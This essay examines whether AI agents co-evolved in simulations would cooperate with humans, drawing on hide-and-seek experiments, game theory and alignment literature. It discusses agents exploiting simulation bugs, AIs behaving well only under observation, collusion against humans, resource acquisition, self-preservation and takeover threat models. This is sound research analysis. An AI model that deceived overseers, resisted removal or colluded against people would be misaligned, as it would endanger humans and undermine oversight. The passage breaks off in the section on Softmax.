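# Would AI Agents Co-Evolved in Simulated Worlds Cooperate with Humans?

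## How agents are co-evolved in a simulation, and what cooperating with humans would mean

Co-evolving AI agents means placing a population of them in a simulated world and letting them compete, cooperate and reproduce over many generations, so that the traits of successful agents spread. Researchers have used this method since the early 1990s, mostly with simple programs and virtual creatures. It matters for AI safety because it could in principle produce agents with abilities and ways of treating others that nobody designed. Some people argue that agents bred to very high fitness in such a world would be unlikely to cooperate with humans. Others expect cooperation to emerge from the process itself, and still others think a human breeder could select for it.

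### The training loop

A run starts with a population of agents. Each agent is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, which are usually random at first. The agents act in a shared world, which may be as simple as a grid with food on it or as elaborate as a physics simulator, and what happens to each agent depends partly on what the others do. The simulation then scores the agents by the points they win in a game or by whether they gather enough resources to reproduce. High scorers leave more copies than low scorers. The software deliberately makes the copies inexact by changing some of the numbers at random or mixing the numbers of two parents. The new generation enters the world and the cycle begins again.

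An agent's fitness is the number of copies or descendants it leaves under the rules of the simulation. Calling an agent fit is not praise. Two agents that leave the same number of copies are equally fit, even if one did it by finding more food and the other by keeping its rivals away from the food.

Selection becomes co-evolution when each agent's fitness depends on other agents that are changing too. An agent bred to cross an obstacle course faces the same course in every generation, so once it crosses reliably there is little left to select for, whereas an agent bred to catch other agents faces prey that keep getting better at escape. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on making AI systems follow human intentions, similarly describes co-evolution as a process in which other evolving agents generate part of the environment.

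Agents can be co-evolved with an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds them, or with reinforcement learning. In an evolutionary algorithm, the numbers that determine an agent's behavior typically stay the same for its whole life, and improvement comes from discarding some agents and copying others. In reinforcement learning, the training software adjusts an agent's numbers after each stretch of play so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this for several agents in a shared environment, each learning from its own reward signal. In self-play, which can be used with either method, an agent's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself, so they improve as it does.

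These techniques share a history. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) lists early self-play experiments that used genetic algorithms; Karl Sims's 1994 creatures, whose bodies and behaviour co-evolved in a simulated three-dimensional world; and Tierra, a 1992 system in which computer programs competed for computational resources. It also lists the reinforcement-learning systems that reached superhuman play in backgammon, Go and several video games.

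All of these methods raise the same question about cooperation, because in each of them the behaviour that persists is the behaviour that scored well against others who were also adapting. In the mathematics of selection, as Taylor and Nowak (2007) describe it in *Transforming the Dilemma*, payoff determines fitness, and reproduction can be genetic or cultural. A strategy spreads when its bearers have offspring or when others imitate or learn it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also count gradient descent as a selection pressure, and they regard it as the most salient one in the making of today's most powerful systems. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's weights step by step to improve its score on a training objective.

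The analogy is limited because a designer can write a reward signal that lets all agents do well at once. By contrast, in a population of fixed size, each additional copy of one agent takes another's place, so only relative success counts. Hammond and colleagues list as largely unanswered the question of whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

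### Hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, ran the best-known experiment in which agents set each other ever harder problems. They trained the agents through self-play with reinforcement learning, so the agents did not reproduce. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved about a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode. After that, at every time step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents received nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

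At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Some 75 million episodes later the seekers had learned to push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. Within another 10 million the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building. By 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter, although the researchers had expected the contest to end once the hiders locked the ramps. The hiders then learned to lock every box first.

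Each of these strategies made the other side's current strategy inadequate. The researchers call such a self-generated sequence of problems an "autocurriculum". Riding a box worked only because the simulator let an agent push itself along while it stood on an object it was gripping. Nobody had intended this, but the rules permitted it and selection for score favored it. The researchers report that their agents were generally very good at exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment. They also think this particular game has no room for more than the six stages they saw.

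Such results are one reason to consider this route to capable AI. Baker and colleagues argue that an agent trained on a task its designer specified has little room to improve once it has solved the task, and that writing out tasks of unlimited complexity by hand is unlikely to work. Competing agents create new tasks for each other, and co-evolution among organisms produced the complexity of life on Earth. According to Hammond and colleagues, some researchers regard evolution-inspired methods as one of the more promising ways to reach highly general agents. The hide-and-seek evidence for generality is modest. Agents with that training did slightly better than agents without it on three of five new tests of memory and manipulation. Developers build today's leading systems differently. They first train a large model on human-written text and then adapt it to human preferences, so any competition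 among such models starts with agents that already have many human habits.

### The donation game

The hiders worked well as a team and divided the labour, often each fetching its own box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. But this teamwork required no sacrifice, because all hiders on a team shared one reward and none could gain by leaving the work to the others. Biologists who study the evolution of cooperation are usually concerned with a harder case, and Taylor and Nowak warn that in this field "cooperation" means something more specific than working together.

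The donation game isolates the harder case. An agent may pay a cost c to give another agent a larger benefit b. Let b = 3 and c = 1, with both measured in fitness. When two agents meet and each decides whether to help the other, the payoffs to the first agent are these:

| | The other agent helps | The other agent does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **The first agent helps** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **The first agent does not help** | 3 | 0 |

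An agent is better off by 1 if it does not help, whatever the other agent does. Yet two agents who both help get 2 each, while two who both refuse get nothing. A situation like this, where each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. The donation game is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous social dilemma.

Suppose that in a large population, a share x of the agents always help (the cooperators) and the rest never do (the defectors). The population is well-mixed, meaning that any two agents are equally likely to meet, and every encounter is a one-off between strangers. A cooperator loses 1 in each encounter and receives 3 whenever its partner is a cooperator, so its expected payoff is 3x − 1. A defector receives the same help and gives up nothing, so its expected payoff is 3x. The population's average payoff is x(3x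 − 1) + (1 − x)(3x) = 2x.

The replicator equation, the standard model of how strategies spread under selection, ties the growth of a strategy to its advantage over that average. For the cooperators, the rate of change of x is x multiplied by their payoff minus the average payoff:

dx/dt = x[(3x − 1) − 2x] = −x(1 − x)

With b and c left as letters, the same steps give

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x)

The right-hand side is negative whenever the population contains both types, so the share of cooperators falls towards zero. A population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way only until a copying change produces a defector, which eventually happens in a simulation that copies agents with variation. The defector collects 3 per encounter while the cooperators around it collect 2, so the share of cooperators starts to fall.

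The benefit b has dropped out of the equation because cooperators and defectors receive help equally often, so it raises both payoffs by the same amount. If helping were worth 300 to the recipient instead of 3, cooperators would disappear at the same speed. Only the cost c affects that speed. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2020), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, solved the equation numerically for b = 1.8 and c = 0.3, starting with 19 cooperators for every defector. The cooperators had practically vanished after about 25 units of time. At c = 1, the same decline takes less than a third as long.

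Selection in this model also makes the population worse off. Average payoff is 2x, so it falls from 1.9, when 95% of agents cooperate, to zero as the cooperators die out. This happens because selection favours agents that do better than their neighbours at each moment, and defectors always do better by exactly the payoff a cooperator gives up by helping.

This result assumes that agents have no memory and cannot tell a cooperator from a defector, and that a cooperator's help is no more likely to reach another cooperator than anyone else. Cooperation can survive in the donation game only if some further condition, such as kinship or reciprocity, directs enough of the benefit to those who help. Some useful acts of help are not donation games. Taylor and Nowak mention the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind the same drift and clearing it is worthwhile even for a driver who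 gets no assistance. Cooperators and defectors can coexist in that game without any special mechanism. As a baseline, the calculation shows that selection removes helping when it leaves the helper worse off and encounters are random and unrepeated.

### Three outcomes that go by the name of cooperation

In the donation game, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another agent, whatever the motive. Cooperation between evolved agents and humans can refer to three different outcomes, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

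Agents may cooperate with each other. This is the easiest outcome to measure in a simulation, because everyone involved is inside it, but it may not be good for people. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion, meaning cooperation between AI systems where people want them to compete, as one of three basic ways systems of many agents go wrong. For example, two pricing programs can cooperate to keep prices high, which makes customers pay more.

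Agents may cooperate with humans in the sense of working well with them, which is largely a matter of skill: anticipating what a person will do, following human conventions, and coping with a partner who is slow or changes her mind. An agent that has only ever met agents like itself may lack this skill entirely, however generous it is to them. Many theoretical results about agents that learn together assume that the others learn in the same or a very similar way. Hammond and colleagues consider this unrealistic and want developers to test agents with unfamiliar partners as well as in unfamiliar environments. An agent can also have this skill and be indifferent to people's interests, like a fraudster who works well with people until he takes their money.

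Agents may care what happens to people. This concern is a cooperative value if it persists when cooperating no longer benefits the agent. A cooperative disposition requires less. It is a stable tendency to cooperate across situations, including new ones, and may exist only because cooperating has benefited the agent in all of them so far. While cooperating is beneficial, agents with and without the value may behave identically, so observers learn little about whether an agent has the value by watching it cooperate. Hammond and colleagues suggest building test environments that contain "honeypots", such as a chance to defect against other agents when the situation implies that nobody is watching.

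Humans are outsiders because they were not in the population in which selection took place. If an agent in the donation game gives up 1 unit of fitness so that a human gains 3, the human's gain does not add to the fitness of any agent in the population unless the simulation's designers made it count.

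## The case that highly fit evolved agents would not cooperate with humans

The pessimistic case starts from the position of humans as outsiders to the simulation. Philosophers and AI-risk researchers have each argued for parts of it, often with other kinds of AI in mind. Assembled for agents bred in a simulation, the parts make this argument:

1. Selection in a simulation favours only traits that raise fitness under the simulation's rules.
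2. Humans are absent from the simulation, or they are present but helping them adds nothing to an agent's fitness.
3. Selection therefore does not favour concern for humans.
4. Agents may still evolve to cooperate with each other, but that cooperation depends on kinship, repeated dealings or comparable power.
5. Humans who meet the agents after their release do not reliably offer any of these.
6. Evolved agents are therefore unlikely to cooperate with humans.

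### Why selection passes over humans

The philosopher David Chalmers comes close to making the first half of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He asks how people could give acceptable values to machines more intelligent than themselves. Programmers who build an AI directly can try to write in its values, but those who evolve one control only the starting state, the algorithm and the conditions of the run. Chalmers finds evolving AI particularly worrying, because systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are "not especially likely to defer to other species such as ourselves".

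This claim is cautious, and it is about deference, which is more demanding than cooperation. Two companies can cooperate without either taking orders from the other. Chalmers adds that people keep some control over evolved values because they can select for the kinds of action they want. That would be domestication, in which a breeder chooses which individuals reproduce.

Chalmers's safety advice conflicts with this remedy. He wants developers to build early AI in virtual worlds and keep information about humans out of them. He thinks an AI far more intelligent than humans could work out how to get its keepers to release it if it could talk to them or even just read human texts. But developers cannot select agents for treating humans well if the agents never encounter humans or anything like them. The more completely a virtual world excludes information about humans, the more certain it is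 that humans have no bearing on which agents are selected. Chalmers thinks it is impossible to seal a simulation perfectly, since merely observing it lets information out, and he recommends the precaution mainly for the early stages.

If nothing in the simulation ever triggers an agent's attitude to humans, that attitude does not affect how many copies the agent leaves, so selection will not remove it. But selection will not produce it or protect it from random copying changes either, and an agent that starts with random weights is very unlikely to have it. The argument so far is therefore a reason to expect evolved agents to have no particular attitude to humans.

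### Why very high fitness matters

"Very high fitness" has to mean high compared with agents that evolved elsewhere, because in a population of fixed size the average agent in every generation leaves exactly one copy. Agents from a long and severe process of selection would out-reproduce agents from a short and lenient one if both were put into the same world.

Selection for fitness removes generosity that causes agents to leave fewer copies of themselves. Suppose half the agents in a population help any creature in difficulty, including creatures that can never help them in return, and therefore leave 1% fewer copies per generation than the other agents. The ratio of generous to ungenerous agents then falls by 1% each generation. After 100 generations the generous agents are down to 27% of the population, and after 1,000 to about one in 23,000. If they leave only 0.01% fewer copies, they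 still make up 47.5% of the population after 1,000 generations, and it takes 100,000 generations to reduce them to about one in 22,000.

Population size also affects whether generosity survives. Luck influences which agents leave copies, and in a population of N agents it outweighs any difference in fitness much smaller than 1/N. If generosity lowers fitness by 0.01%, generous agents may take over or vanish by chance in a population of 1,000, but with a million agents the same disadvantage is well above the threshold. Long runs in large populations can therefore eliminate generosity that selection would not remove in a smaller experiment.

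Cooperation that benefits the agent survives strong selection. Selection should even improve it by making agents better at distinguishing partners who can return help from those who can't. But this only happens if the simulated world contains creatures that can't return help. If every creature an agent meets is a potential partner, distinguishing between them brings no advantage and may take some effort, so the agents could keep helping whatever they meet. High fitness counts against kindness to humans mainly when kindness to creatures in a similar position reduced an agent's fitness in the simulation.

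### Cooperation among agents that leaves humans out

Most pessimists accept that evolved agents could cooperate with each other, but they argue that whatever sustains this cooperation would be missing between the agents and people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain cooperation and argues that several could lead AIs to cooperate with one another but not with humans.

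Kin selection spreads a tendency to help relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same tendency. It favors helping when relatedness is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is one third. Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but his conclusion still holds. In a varied population, an agent's relatedness to its close copies is easily above the threshold. A human carries none of the agent's code, so relatedness is zero and kin selection does not favor helping the human, however large the benefit. Hendrycks points out that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not like AIs to treat them the way humans treat cows.

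Reciprocity doesn't require kinship, but the other party must have something to give. Hendrycks thinks it might work between humans and AIs of similar ability, but expects it to end once AIs are far more capable, much as people often cooperate with each other and rarely with ravens. An economist might answer that even an agent that is better at everything has limited time, so it can still gain by trading with a less capable one. This argument is much weaker for software that can copy itself whenever it needs another worker, but it keeps some force because the copies need hardware and electricity, which people may own.

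Groups of cooperators can also outcompete other groups. This would help humans only if groups that include them beat groups made up only of AIs, which Hendrycks thinks will not happen unless the humans add something. He warns that competition between groups also makes their members more aggressive towards outsiders. He gives the example of chimpanzees, which regularly help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

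Hendrycks is writing about the economy, where companies and armed forces adopt some AIs and drop others, and this limits what his paper can show about a simulation. People do much of the selecting in an economy, so an AI that was useful to nobody would have trouble spreading. He argues that competition between developers weakens this human influence, because developers accept less transparent and less controllable systems in exchange for performance. Agents in a simulation have no customers, so their lack of concern for humans is easier to explain. But whoever runs a simulation writes the scoring rule and can stop the run, and nobody has that power over an economy. His analysis of kinship and reciprocity therefore applies to simulated agents better than his account of why human influence weakens.

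*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) argues that once an AI is much more powerful than most humans, treating them well may no longer be in its interest. The paper surveys proposals for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Some writers it discusses expect AIs to become altruistic under competition, or to find altruism rational. The paper replies that tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, is a good strategy only if both players are equally powerful and have the same options.

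Some of the support for this argument comes from human behaviour. If exploiting the weak is useful in evolution, humans should do it when they can. The psychological studies cited found that people who feel powerful value the less powerful less and regard them as objects to manipulate. They also tend to ignore social norms and feel less compassion when others suffer. This evidence comes from only one species, so it suggests that other evolved agents might exploit the weak but doesn't show that selection usually produces such behaviour.

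Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude from this that AIs of similar power might cooperate with each other and collectively exploit humans. If they are right, seeing agents cooperate with each other in a simulation should not reassure us much, because agents that work well together would be more dangerous to outsiders than agents that fight each other.

Humans might try to join such a coalition by making agreements with its members. AIs may have a reason to let others inspect them, because a party that can check another's intentions has less to fear from a deal. But Sotala and Yampolskiy expect this pressure for openness to last only while an AI needs the others more than they need it. Mutual inspection would also be difficult with humans, who cannot let others inspect their minds and might not understand the code they were shown. The law may not help humans much either. The economist Robin Hanson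 has argued that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers answers that a much more powerful AI with sufficiently different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants.

### Whether living with humans would make up for it

People could try to supply the missing conditions after the agents' release by dealing with them repeatedly and treating them well. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI built on the same principles as the human brain, argues that good treatment is not enough. His post *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward* proposes that an AGI would get prosocial goals from the right innate social instincts combined with the right life experience. An earlier post in the series, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, estimates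 that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch during life. Byrnes attributes the innate drives, including those behind altruism, to the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in loving human families, and Byrnes says the stories often end with someone losing a limb. Both species cooperate within their groups, so selection has given them social instincts, but a human upbringing does not reliably extend those instincts to humans. The same could be true of co-evolved agents. Evolving in a richly social simulation might well give them social instincts suited to the other agents in it, but they would encounter humans only during their lifetimes, after those instincts had evolved.

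The animal evidence is anecdotal, and Byrnes gives no count of the wolves and chimpanzees that hurt nobody. Dogs, which descend from wolves, show that breeding can change instincts. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how human social instincts operate so that developers could build them into an AGI, preferably without the ones behind rage and lust for power. But even if they did, he thinks competition in a world with many AGIs would create pressure to replace generous ones with ruthlessly selfish ones, so selection against unprofitable kindness could continue after the agents left the simulation.

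However, Byrnes expects an AI that keeps learning to eventually settle into whatever behaviour suits its innate disposition and the world it lives in, with its early environment mattering less over time. Hostile habits that agents had learned in a simulation could then fade once they lived among humans, though any that selection had made innate would remain. But he adds that an AGI may quickly take irreversible actions, or modify itself in ways that lock in its early desires.

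### Why indifference is weaker than hostility

The premises give no reason to expect evolved agents to cooperate with humans. To conclude that cooperation is unlikely, we must also assume that a cooperative attitude to humans rarely arises by accident. This is plausible for something as specific as concern for human welfare, but less plausible for cooperative behaviour, which could be a by-product of habits that evolved for other partners.

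Hostility could be a by-product too. In a simulation where strangers are usually raiders, agents that attack first would leave more copies, and agents from that simulation might attack a human on sight. If strangers were nearly always useful partners instead, the agents might start by offering a human help. The argument applies equally to both populations, because neither world contains humans, so it can't be used to predict which reaction people would meet. That prediction requires evidence about how evolved cooperation extends to outsiders.

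Once released, the agents would probably run on machines that people own and power. For as long as that lasted, they would have good reason to deal with people, whatever they valued. Some might only pretend to cooperate. The argument most strongly supports the prediction that the agents would lack cooperative values.

The prediction that AIs would be "selfish" is more modest than it may sound. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. On this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people develop a more intelligent AI that happens to be harder for humans to interpret, even though those people might consider it very cooperative. The definition is about effects on human control, so an AI can meet it without any ill will and without ever refusing a request.

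Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that if AIs are powerful enough, mere indifference to human survival could be sufficient to threaten it. They quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that an AI need not hate people to have other uses for their atoms. They also describe an argument by Omohundro and Bostrom that gaining resources and continuing to exist help an agent pursue almost any goal. Chalmers similarly argues that if a very powerful AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. Even if the AI valued all conscious or intelligent life, their prospects would be unclear.

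Indifferent agents are therefore dangerous only if they are powerful and their goals conflict with what humans need. An indifferent agent that gathers 50 units of food in a grid world and then stops endangers no one. Agents bred for very high fitness are less likely to stop so soon. In most simulated worlds that allow it, an agent would leave more copies of itself by taking more resources and resisting removal. Hendrycks lists resource acquisition, self-preservation, self-copying and cunning deception among the traits that could give an AI an edge. Agents with these traits could come into conflict with people over land, energy or computers even if they had evolved no attitude toward people.

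### What the conclusion assumes

The conclusion that highly fit evolved agents would be unlikely to cooperate with humans depends on all of the following assumptions. The first is needed for the conclusion to matter in practice.

- Co-evolution can produce agents capable enough for their treatment of humans to be important. Byrnes is sceptical of this route. His post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* accepts that automated search may adjust a handful of settings within a learning algorithm that humans designed, but he does not count this in favour of the analogy. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, takes artificial evolution seriously as a way to human-level AI and gives it only a secondary role, behind the emulation of human brains. One of his reasons is an objection by Shulman and Bostrom: intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and humans would still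 find themselves on a planet where it had.

- The designers do not make human welfare count towards fitness, and they do not breed the agents for good treatment of humans. If they do either, selection has something to work on, although it may still produce agents that only behave well under observation.

- The agents do not start with human habits. Random starting weights satisfy this assumption. A population that starts from models trained on human text does not.

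- Cooperation stays tied to the conditions under which it evolved. If agents acquire a broad habit of helping and nothing in their world punishes it, some of that help may go to humans.

- Humans have little that the agents need and little power to withhold it. This is least likely to be true just after release and becomes more likely as the agents gain abilities and resources of their own.

- Intelligence does not bring moral concern with it. Chalmers contrasts David Hume's view, on which a perfectly rational being can have any values whatever, with Immanuel Kant's, on which a fully rational being is also moral. He leans towards Hume without being certain. Hendrycks notes that for moral reasoning to protect humans, there must be moral truths that reason can discover, those truths must be good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs must choose to act on them. He allows that all of this could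 be so and thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on it.

- Nothing that happens after the simulation changes the agents enough. Their developers could train them further, and people could build institutions that make cooperation pay. Hendrycks himself considers incentives, artificial consciences and institutions more promising than kinship or reciprocity, though he says that every one of these measures has flaws.

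## The case that co-evolution can produce values humans could live with

Optimists accept that selection rewards only fitness, but they disagree with pessimists about which traits make social agents fit and how much a simulation's designers can shape the result. Some expect capable social agents to develop much the same morality wherever they evolve. Others would recreate the conditions that gave humans their values, or use simulations to discover which types of mind turn out to be kind. The company Softmax is trying to train agents that learn to become parts of a larger whole, which it hopes will one day include people.

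### Convergence on morality

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall looks for traits that would survive competition among AIs and also make AIs more likely to treat others well. If such traits exist, developers could give them to early agents without fearing that later competition would remove them.

Foresight is a plausible example of a trait that selection would favour and that would also benefit an agent's partners. Suppose two agents play the donation game repeatedly. In each round, an agent can give up 1 point (c) to give the other 3 (b), and each stops helping for good once the other refuses. Refusing gains an agent 1 point today but loses it 2 at every later meeting. An agent that considers only today refuses, and ends up with less than one that plans ahead and helps. The AI researcher Mark Waser claims more generally that intelligent agents become cooperative. If he is right, breeding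 agents for very high fitness could make them safer, provided that success in their world depends on intelligence.

However, foresight has this effect only when the partner can help in return, and the pessimists doubt that humans could offer much to far more capable AIs. A defender could reply that if strong agents are watching, an agent that abandons a weak partner could lose their trust. This protects humans only if the strong agents care how humans fare, or see how an agent treats humans as evidence of how it would treat other agents.

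*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026), a philosophical paper on relations between humans and AIs, develops the convergence argument more fully. Sharks and dolphins are only distantly related, but both have streamlined bodies because they adapted to similar surroundings. Social agents also face similar problems, so they may arrive at similar norms. The paper's example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, since groups without such a rule tend to die out. The argument requires only that agents who must cooperate to survive have reason to accept these norms, not that the norms are moral facts that exist independently of all agents.

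Some anthropologists hold a related theory of human morality called Morality as Cooperation. On this theory, people regard behaviour as good if it has helped groups like theirs cooperate and as bad if it has disrupted cooperation. That would explain why nobody attaches moral weight to preferring vanilla to chocolate, and why societies that punish murder at home have glorified killing in war.

Sekatskaya's example has the same limit, because a rule against killing members of one's own group protects humans only if the agents count humans as members. She points out that people have widened their moral concern from the tribe to all of humanity and to animals, and she thinks it could extend to digital beings. But most people still eat animals, so the precedent is only partly reassuring. Her prediction that artificial agents could converge on human-friendly values also depends on their living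 in a society where cooperation remains mutually beneficial, and the pessimists expect that condition to fail.

Sekatskaya then considers an AI that can rewrite itself, and so could delete its moral sense as soon as it no longer needed humans. She answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. People who care about babies would refuse the pill, even for a reward and even if they were certain to face no consequences. Likewise, an AI that wholeheartedly identified with its concern for humans would not want to lose it.

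This is a good reply for a single agent that already has the concern. But it doesn't explain how the agent acquired that concern, and an agent indifferent to humans would have no more reason to change than a caring one. The reply is also weaker for a population. Suppose one agent in a thousand takes the pill and deletes its moral sense, and these agents and their descendants leave 1% more copies per generation than the rest. They will make up half the population after about 700 generations.

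Sekatskaya adds that the AI must be free to develop its own character and must have legal rights, including protection against others overwriting its values without its consent. Otherwise, she argues, it will treat human values as constraints imposed by force and pretend to accept them. These conditions fit badly with co-evolution, in which the software alters copies of agents and discards agents without their consent. She regards convergence as one possibility and puts more trust in a social contract between humans and AIs. Her prediction, like Hall's and Waser's, is untested for AIs more capable than people.

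### Re-running the causes of human values

In 2022, AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa suggested that developers could try to imitate the parts of human evolution that mattered for values, since evolution has produced human values at least once. He gave this less than a 20% chance of being a good idea. He meant it as a fallback in case nobody finds a way to specify human values and put them into an AI.

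With unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the past, developers could simulate human evolution and obtain simulated humans. Without that knowledge, but with the same computing power, they could simulate the whole evolution of an intelligent alien species. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested this in an earlier essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, which asks when it would be good for an AI that does not share our goals to inherit the future. The aliens might end up with values worth having, even though those values were not exactly ours.

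Developers have neither the computing power nor the knowledge to recreate all of human evolution, so Kwa would keep only the features that matter for values. His candidates include genes that determine brain architecture, the ability to learn what others are thinking by asking them, and pair-bonding, which makes romantic love possible. He took seriously the possibility that fewer than 100 such features would be enough to produce a future half as good as one guided by what humans would want after full reflection. The agents' values might be settled by the time they were about as intelligent as elephants. Developers could then use ordinary reinforcement learning to make them far more intelligent, and perhaps breed the last few generations for willingness to cooperate with other species.

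The main objection is that human values may depend on accidents of our history. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite psychological and neuroscientific evidence that these values are highly complex, that people pursue more than pleasure, and that people often do not know what they value. If so, a designer could easily leave out something important without noticing. Kwa responds by distinguishing a list of human values from the process that produced them. Removing one item from the list, such as novelty, might make the future much worse, but a small change to the process might change the resulting values only a little.

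People raised in very different societies still share many values, which gives this reply some support. But they also share nearly all their genes, so this is weak evidence about what a different course of evolution would produce. One critic of Kwa's proposal thought that evolution restarted from chimpanzees might well produce creatures with values fairly similar to ours, but that this would be hard to achieve from the first self-replicating molecules. The same critic noted that even people from the same culture disagree about whether simulated minds matter morally. Evolution has not so far selected for either answer, yet a powerful species that could run billions of such minds might create a paradise or a catastrophe depending on whether it thought they mattered.

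Values like ours also do not guarantee good treatment of us. A simulated species might love its children, make art and care about fairness, yet treat humans, who would be outsiders to it, as humans have treated other animals. A second critic said the plan would succeed only by a standard so low that a violent, hot-tempered human raised on an alien planet could also meet it.

A more optimistic reader thought that most human values could emerge from repeated games in which everybody can gain, without anything as elaborate as simulated evolution. This reader doubted that respect for weaker creatures would emerge that way and suggested a special game to produce it. In each round, each agent would be either a human or an animal and would have to choose how to treat animals before knowing which. The game addresses the outsider problem more directly than most proposals do. But an agent that may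 be the animal in the next round has a selfish reason to protect animals. Once it leaves the simulation and knows that it will never be a human, it has no such reason to protect humans. The game would have to instill a habit or value that outlasts the incentive.

Kwa thought the plan would probably be uncompetitive, because simulating the evolution of an entire species would take many orders of magnitude more computing than other ways of building AI. But natural evolution is very inefficient at producing intelligence, so a simulation could avoid much of that computing, and some of the most computationally demanding parts may not affect values. Kwa thought developers might agree to pay the remaining cost if it were three times that of ordinary AI, but might not if it were a thousand times.

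These savings conflict with the reply about human history. Nobody knows which features of evolution produced our values, so a designer can't know which ones are safe to leave out. If the designer replaces genes, childhood learning and the ancestral environment with simpler substitutes, the simulation may have little in common with the process Kwa wanted to copy. The fact that evolution produced human values would then give us little reason to trust the outcome.

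A simulated species could also build dangerous AI. Kwa replied that by the time this mattered, the species would be superintelligent, and that if it could not solve the problem, humans could not have solved it either. That is true, but it leaves humans no safer. Byrnes's worry about competition after release applies too. Neither Kwa's plan nor Christiano's has been tested.

### Raising altruists in a closed simulation

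In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes a way to develop altruistic AI without replaying evolution. He predicts that artificial general intelligence will work on the same principles as the human brain and will therefore be humanlike. Researchers could build many designs for such a mind, raise agents of each design in simulated societies and measure how altruistic they became. They would then improve the best designs and repeat the process with more intelligent agents. Cannell calls an agent altruistic if it learns what others value and pursues it for them, or if it increases their power to get whatever they want.

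The agents would grow up, cooperate and compete without knowing that their world was a simulation. Its designers would arrange situations in which an agent's choice had serious effects on others who wanted something different. Panels of human judges would score the choices, and simpler AI systems would learn to predict the judges' scores so that researchers could evaluate many more agents. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts. Cannell argues that the agents could not learn to deceive the judges because they would never find out about the scores.

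In the final test, one agent gains magical powers over its world. It can sacrifice its own life to revive all the other agents and empower them permanently, or it can rule forever to their detriment. Researchers could then judge the empowered agents' choices by copying the other agents out of several finished worlds and asking them which world they would like to live in.

Cannell considers the agents' development the central difficulty. A young agent needs selfish goals to acquire skills and power, and its concern for others has to take over later. He notes that even very altruistic adults may have been selfish as children, so a low early score would not justify rejecting a design. Researchers would have to evaluate agents many times as they matured and became more capable.

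This plan should take far less computing power than simulating the evolution of a species. Cannell estimated in 2022 that an early human-level AI would need 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics processors, and that 1,000 processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at the speed of real life or faster, but only if the agents shared most of their memories and skills. He warns that too much sharing would produce a hive mind. Sharing could also make the test too easy. An agent may help near-copies of itself because they are so similar to it, which is little evidence that it would help a human.

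The outsider problem arises here too, because the agents would be showing altruism to each other. The best answer on Cannell's behalf is that he wants agents to have a general ability to learn what others value, which could work for humans as soon as an agent met them. He also expects advanced AI to absorb human languages and culture, which would make the agents less different from people. Several years earlier, Sotala and Yampolskiy considered value learning and human-like architectures the most promising long-term approaches to safe AI, and Cannell's plan combines the two. But an agent could care about every creature in its world and still not care about the humans who had kept it in a simulation and watched its friends die. Researchers could reduce this risk by filling the worlds with creatures that differ greatly in body, intelligence and power.

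Keeping the scores secret only partly solves the problem of deception, because researchers would still choose designs by their scores and could favour those that only looked altruistic. No one has tested the full plan, which ends with a choice between self-sacrifice and power.

### Softmax and organic alignment

The company Softmax is already training agents. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming service Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, founded Softmax with the engineer David Bloomin in 2025, according to Deep Tech Week's *Softmax*. The company's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines alignment as sharing fundamental goals. In "organic alignment", individuals who depend on each other adopt the shared goal of helping their group flourish. The founders' favourite example is the body, in which muscle and liver cells do different work but share the goal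 of keeping the organism healthy.

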